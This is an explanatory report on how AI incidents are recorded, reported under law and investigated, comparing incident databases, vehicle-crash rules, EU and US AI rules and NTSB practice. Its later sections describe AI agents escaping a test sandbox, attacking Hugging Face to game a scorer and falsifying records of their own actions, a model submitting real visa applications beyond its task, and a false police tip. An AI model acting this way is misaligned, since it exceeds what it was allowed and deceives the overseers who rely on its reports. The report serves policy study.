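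Security researchers commonly follow *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, which means telling the maker of a flawed product first and publishing after an agreed time for repair. The delay gives the maker time to prepare a repair before publication can help attackers, and eventual publication tells users that they need the repair and gives the maker more reason to hurry. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which the MITRE Corporation maintains, gives each published flaw a standard name so that people discussing or repairing it know they mean the same one.

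A flaw is a hazard, so people can record and fix it before anyone exploits it. They do not need exposure data to act, since a single confirmed flaw may justify a repair.

AI flaws fit this arrangement badly, partly because a model may fail only some of the time. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 200 conversations about a certain drug. If the developer tries to reproduce the problem in 100 conversations, the chance of seeing nothing wrong is

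0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

The developer could easily dismiss a true report. After retraining the model, the developer would need about 600 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate had fallen below one in 200.

Models from different companies may also share a weakness, because the companies use similar training methods and data. A researcher who tells only one developer before publishing will expose the others, but telling all of them makes the weakness harder to keep secret.

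Repairs are also less definite, because a developer can retrain the model, filter its answers or change its instructions but may be unable to point to one faulty line of code and show that it is gone. Gailmard and colleagues note that companies which adapt a general-purpose model for their own products can weaken its safety features, so the original developer's repair may not last. A useful entry for an AI flaw would therefore need to list the models tested, the number of attempts and failures, and the date of the test. Someone would also have to repeat the test after each major update.

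### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) records events, as MAUDE does, but nobody is required to report them. Sean McGregor presented it in a 2021 paper as a way to prevent repeated failures by cataloguing incidents. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), it now covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. Because the harm can be alleged, editors can add a case before anyone has established the cause. The definition also includes near misses.

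Members of the public submit reports, and a leaderboard encourages them to send more. The reports are mostly news articles, academic papers and official investigations. Editors approve each one and decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database.

Separating incidents from reports prevents heavy news coverage from making one event look like many. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a set of 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, almost five reports per incident. In one incident, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. The figure was 54 workers treated in one article's headline and 24 sent to hospital in another's. The editors filed both articles under one incident, so a reader can compare the accounts and a researcher will count the event once.

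The database has two further categories. A *variant* shares its causes, harms and type of system with an earlier incident. An *issue*, which is similar to a hazard, is an alleged harm that has not yet happened or been detected. The variant category is useful for AI because one model can repeat the same mistake for thousands of users, but somebody has to decide when two mistakes are the same.

Editors make these decisions by hand, which limits how quickly the database can grow. Russo and colleagues trained language-processing models to rank existing incidents by their similarity to a new report, so that an editor could choose from a short list. Using the full description as well as the title improved the rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points. The approach could save editors time, but they would still have to decide what counts as an incident.

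AIID uses several classification schemes, or *taxonomies*, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. A scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classifies harms and separates those that have occurred from those that may occur. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what a system was for, what technology it used and why it failed, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has one taxonomy of causes and another of harms.

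Sidhu and colleagues think such variety can be useful because researchers can use the schemes to answer different questions. But nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database, so a researcher who filters incidents by cause may see only the cases that a volunteer or research group had time to label.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 paper by Paeth and other AIID editors identifies harms that build up across many cases as a persistent problem for indexing. An editor can file a robot puncturing a can much more easily than a chatbot that slightly worsens the mental health of many users, because the chatbot's harm can't be tied to a particular day or conversation.

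### Other AI registers

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also takes submissions from the public. It counts a sudden event as an incident if it amounts to a crisis, a loss or a similar upheaval. The event need only have the potential to cause harm, but it must already be public.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker puts more emphasis on classification. It uses two MIT taxonomies. One sorts causes by who or what acted, whether the result was intended, and when it occurred, and the other divides harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains. This makes kinds of harm easier to compare, but MIT designed the categories for anticipated risks, so they may not suit every actual incident.

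The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that finds incidents in reputable news media. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be an injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

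In 2025 the OECD used the same definition in a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, so that organisations in different countries could describe incidents in the same way. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reporters describe how people were using the system, how independently it was acting, and whether several systems were interacting. They also state whether the AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories such as human error, deliberate misuse and overreliance on the system. They can add details about failures in the data, the model or the wider system, and they identify who suffered harm, with options such as children, businesses and trade unions.

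These questions could produce much better records than a news article, if the person filling in the form knows the answers. A patient who knows what a chatbot recommended may not know which version of the model produced it. The developer may be able to identify the version without knowing what happened to the patient. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that some details, such as the number of people harmed, be optional or left for a later report because they are hard to assess early.

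### One near miss under four definitions

Suppose the chatbot from the earlier example recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug to a hospital doctor, who copies it into a prescription. A nurse notices the mistake and the patient receives the correct dose. Registers would treat this near miss in different ways:

| Register | Does the event qualify? | What would have to happen for it to appear? |
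|---|---|---|
| AIID | Yes, as near harm | Somebody submits a report and an editor accepts it |
| AIAAIC | Doubtful, because it is neither public nor clearly a crisis | The event becomes public |
| OECD monitor | Not as an incident, though it might fit a separate "hazard" category for potential harm | A news organisation covers it |
| MAUDE | Yes, if the chatbot is a regulated device and this counts as a malfunction | The manufacturer learns of it, or someone reports it voluntarily |

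If the nurse had missed the mistake and the patient had been injured, the event would clearly have met the AIID and OECD definitions, and probably AIAAIC's once it became public. The definitions disagree most about near misses, which would be the most useful events for preventing an injury.

In practice, the near miss would probably appear in none of the four. The hospital might record it internally, but journalists rarely hear about cases where the patient received the right dose in the end. The nurse may never have heard of AIID, and patient confidentiality would give them reason to hesitate before contacting it.

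### Interpreting the counts

The earlier formula also applies to registers built from news, except that r now depends on what journalists notice and publish. Suppose that people use chatbots three times as much as they did last year, that the rate of harm per use has halved, and that journalists are twice as likely to report each case. The count will rise by a factor of

3 × ½ × 2 = 3.

Someone looking only at the register could conclude that chatbots had become three times as dangerous, even though each use had become half as risky. The count may also fall while harm increases, if editors fall behind or journalists lose interest in a familiar kind of failure.

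News coverage also favours dramatic accidents, which have a date, a place and people to interview. A company's own monitors may catch a fault before any outsider sees it, and a public register has no direct access to those monitors. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest.

It is also unclear what should count as one incident. According to Gomez and colleagues, users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode. A register could count the episode as one incident, as one for each victim, or as thousands every hour, and each choice would produce a different trend. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a percentage it could calculate because it knows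 how many people use ChatGPT. The percentage does not show that ChatGPT caused the problems, but a developer could watch for an abnormal rise, as banks do with losses from fraud. Gomez and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring for harms that have no clear beginning or end.

Public registers also contain little evidence about causes. A journalist may have an injured user's screenshots and a statement from the company, but seldom the system's logs, its instructions or the results of tests before release. Researchers have used language models to suggest causes from incident reports. Those suggestions can guide an investigation but cannot replace the missing logs.

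Even so, researchers and teachers have found uses for these records that do not require the database to be a representative sample. Russo and colleagues cite work that used AIID to teach students about harms from AI and to assess risks in healthcare and hiring. Others have compared the risks developers expect with the harms people report, which can reveal gaps in a company's tests.

A collection of cases can also help regulators test a reporting rule before they rely on it. Gomez and colleagues checked whether ten documented incidents would meet a set of criteria for alerting authorities. In one, a platform for AI agents had exposed its database. The exposure caused limited harm but could have caused much more, and it met the criteria only because they included near misses. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin did not meet them, although the researchers also classed it as a near miss.

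## Compulsory reporting and independent investigation

Journalists and volunteers can record only the failures they hear about, but a law can require a report from the company that holds the logs. The closest precedent for AI is the US rule that requires companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. The basic test was whether the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so companies did not first have to decide whether their software was to blame. For driverless systems, they had to report even crashes that caused only property damage. For driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises,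 the order covered only more serious crashes, such as those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian.

Companies at first had one day to report a serious crash. An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 gave them five days and exempted driverless crashes that caused only minor damage, below about $1,000. The order never covered near misses, so an operator did not have to report a driverless car that stopped inches from a child.

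The best-known case under the order involved Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 and, in a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, admitted filing a false report and paid another $500,000. Both penalties were for Cruise's reporting rather than its car's driving. The car's cameras had filmed the event, so regulators could check the company's account against the video.

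### The rules for AI

The AI rules mostly use triggers that require more judgement than "in use within 30 seconds".

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Not covered |
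| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not covered |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Critical safety incident | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; New York: 72 hours | State agencies; in California, the Office of Emergency Services | Only some cases of deception by a model |
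| Guidance from three US agencies, October 2026 | Control incident or near miss | None that binds | The three agencies | Covered |

A *serious incident* is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that fail to report a serious incident risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

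Article 73 has little practical effect yet. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act and has its own start date of August 2, 2026, but it applies only to providers of high-risk systems. Until the rules defining those systems apply, hardly anyone will have a clear duty under it. The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027.

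The American guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), comes from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. It defines a *control incident* as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set on a task, or the operator's ability to oversee them. An incident can qualify without harming anyone outside the company. An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it. A *control near miss* is an event that fell short of a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

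Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an incident that a reporting rule based on harm would miss. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident.

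### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and was relying on a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment, to keep the agents away from the internet and each other.

The sandbox failed to contain the agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private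 code repositories.

OpenAI had received warnings before its models breached Hugging Face. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports, based on the company's own account, that an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, when Hugging Face cut off access. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had breached it, without saying whose. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on July 21 and published a full report on August 26.

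The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The definition has four branches, the last of which has three conditions:

| Part of the definition | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone tampers with or steals a model, causing death or injury | No |
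| A catastrophic risk comes about, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, | Arguably |
| outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, | Probably |
| in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

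Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the public knew whether the agents had hidden anything. METR's review later found that some had falsified records of their own actions, which strengthens the case for deception. But the agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the staff, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. On the second condition, OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception. The third condition is the hardest to satisfy, since the damage was limited and the law sets no threshold for how much a risk must rise.

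California officials said the breach fell below the reporting threshold. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

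Article 73 of the EU AI Act did not apply because the agents were not part of a high-risk system. Article 55 is a stronger basis for requiring a report, but the Act excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before releasing them. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Regulators' strongest argument rests on that 5%, and OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting if it had tested the research model alone. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

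OpenAI notified the AI Office. On August 29 the European Commission confirmed that the Office had sent formal information requests to several leading developers. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that these included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate incident, known as RubyGems, although the Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Act does not make clear how severe an incident has to be to require a report.

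The October guidance would clearly have covered the Hugging Face breach. It would probably also have covered the escape in May, when agents crossed a boundary that OpenAI had set. A report then would have reached the government about six weeks before the breach. The report might still have changed nothing, because OpenAI had the same information and kept going.

### When the clock starts

Another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months.

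Nearly all of that delay came before detection. California's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the 15-day limit in Article 73 starts when it becomes aware of one. A company that notices nothing for two months and then reports within two weeks would be on time under either rule. Cutting the limit to 72 hours would have warned the Philadelphia police a few days sooner at most. Car crashes rarely go undetected because there is usually a witness or a damaged car.

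A law could shorten the longer delay by requiring companies to monitor their agents and to state all three dates in every report. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the federal guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone.

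### How the NTSB investigates

A report gives the company's version of events, but in aviation the NTSB then investigates what happened. The NTSB has been fully separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975, and it regulates nobody, so it has no rules of its own to defend. It criticised the FAA over the TWA crash, where a regulator investigating itself might have been gentler.

The Board has few staff compared with the industries it covers, so it uses the *party system*. It invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to supply experts. The FAA takes part by right, but lawyers and insurers cannot join. The experts help gather facts under an NTSB investigator. Each party may propose conclusions, but the Board's own staff analyse the evidence, and its members vote on the probable cause.

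The obvious weakness of National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigations is that a manufacturer that expects to be sued helps collect the evidence. The NTSB's main protection is that it sets the terms on which the manufacturer takes part. In 2024, after Boeing shared unpublished details about a panel that had blown out of an airliner, the NTSB stopped giving the company access to information from the investigation.

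The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual findings. It publishes its evidence and recommendations. It cannot force anyone to follow the recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department. If the FAA rejects a recommendation, the public can see the decision and the reasons for it.

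### METR's review

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach had much weaker guarantees of independence. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the planned repairs would work. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

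OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts of what each agent had done and written. After the researchers pointed out gaps, it provided a broader set that brought the total to about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI staff in some depth. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had shut down and made inaccessible.

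The evidence was unreliable in a way that aviation investigators seldom face. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. This weakens the comparison, popular with supporters of industry reporting, between an agent's logs and a flight recorder, because an aircraft can't edit its recorder. For logs to serve the same purpose, developers would have to keep them where agents cannot reach them. The federal guidance calls for evidence collection and secure monitoring.

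Most transcripts were also too long for three people to read. METR gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR says it could not rule out deliberate deception, though it saw no specific case of it.

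METR's independence depended partly on OpenAI's goodwill. The researchers acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of their editing choices, although they stand by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator has no such worry because an airline cannot decline to be investigated. Johnson reports that critics also want the companies to use established cybersecurity firms instead of relying on a small circle of nonprofits.

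The review was still valuable because it established how the agents had cooperated and why they joined in, which outsiders could not have learned from a state form with a date and a short summary. METR published it four weeks after agreeing terms, about as long as the NTSB usually takes to issue a preliminary report. But the most important finding about causes, that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, came from OpenAI's own report, and METR had no mandate to check it.

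For serious cases in future, METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigation or at least review it in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access it thinks they need:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events;
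- interviews with staff; and
- the ability to search the training data for similar behaviour.

It would also help to retrain a model without part of its data, to see whether the behaviour disappears. That would come closer to a controlled experiment than anything the NTSB can do with a crashed aircraft, but the whole process could take weeks or months. METR suggests a narrower first inquiry to give the public the basic facts sooner.

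### Proposals for wider duties

Several groups had proposed compulsory reporting before the breach. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of CSET argued for a hybrid system, with compulsory reports for some incidents, voluntary reports for others, and a channel for the public. This would help with cases like the Philadelphia tip, which the recipient could have reported before the developer noticed it. In *AI Incidents* (2025), they set out standard contents for compulsory reports so that investigators could compare the reports.

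*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) bases compulsory reporting on the developer's own claims about its system. Before deploying a system, the developer would have to make a documented case that it does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would be an incident. The developer would have 24 hours to notify the government, which could then investigate and order other developers to improve their security. If a developer had claimed that no agent could leave its sandbox, it would have to report even one harmless escape. The weakness is that the case is required only before deployment, so it might not yet exist during testing, when the Hugging Face attack happened.

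GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from a research organisation on AI policy, responds directly to the breach with seven changes. Lawmakers would:

1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. cover models in training, in testing and in use within the company;
3. require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator;
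5. specify which data developers must keep;
6. try out safe harbours for candid, early reports; and
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

Arnold and Llerena of LawAI would require reports of the events most likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, even if nobody was harmed. Since such events stop being surprising once people understand them, regulators would need authority to revise the list of reportable events. They also want regulators to have investigative powers, and companies to send a short notice first and the details once they have contained the problem. A bill in Congress would create a federal body to investigate hacks by AI, which would be the nearest equivalent to the NTSB.

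Wider triggers bring more reports, and a small change in the definition can make an enormous difference. Suppose six developers each run 50 million agent tasks a month, and one task in 100,000 produces a reportable event. The agency would receive

6 × 50,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 3,000

reports a month, about a third of what NASA received from aviation in February 2026. If a looser definition caught one task in 1,000, it would receive 300,000. NHTSA's order suggests a way to manage this, since it required prompt reports of serious crashes and monthly reports of lesser ones. Developers could likewise report serious control incidents one by one and submit the rest as periodic totals. If they added the number of tasks their agents had run, the agency would also have the exposure data that public registers lack.

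Reports on single agents may also miss how a failure happened. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system fails once and causes one harm. A report on any one of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would leave out the cooperation that made the attack possible.

Legal exposure may deter reporting more than paperwork does. Hoefer notes that a candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. The European Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but people can still sue. A safe harbour for developers' reports could also cover outside investigators' conclusions, as federal law does for the NTSB's. The Cruise case suggests that any protection should cover honest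 reports of bad events but never false or incomplete ones.

None of these duties works well for open models, whose developers publish them for anyone to download and run. The developer doesn't see the logs and may never discover an incident, so a deadline that runs from discovery might never start. A duty on whoever operates the agent could work for a hospital or a bank, but a criminal would ignore it and a hobbyist might not know about it. Victims would often have to make the first report, as Hugging Face did. In that case, the public learned whose agents were responsible five days later. With an open model, there may be no company to come forward. That makes GovAI's proposal for tracing agents especially important, although someone who controls the software could remove whatever identifies it.
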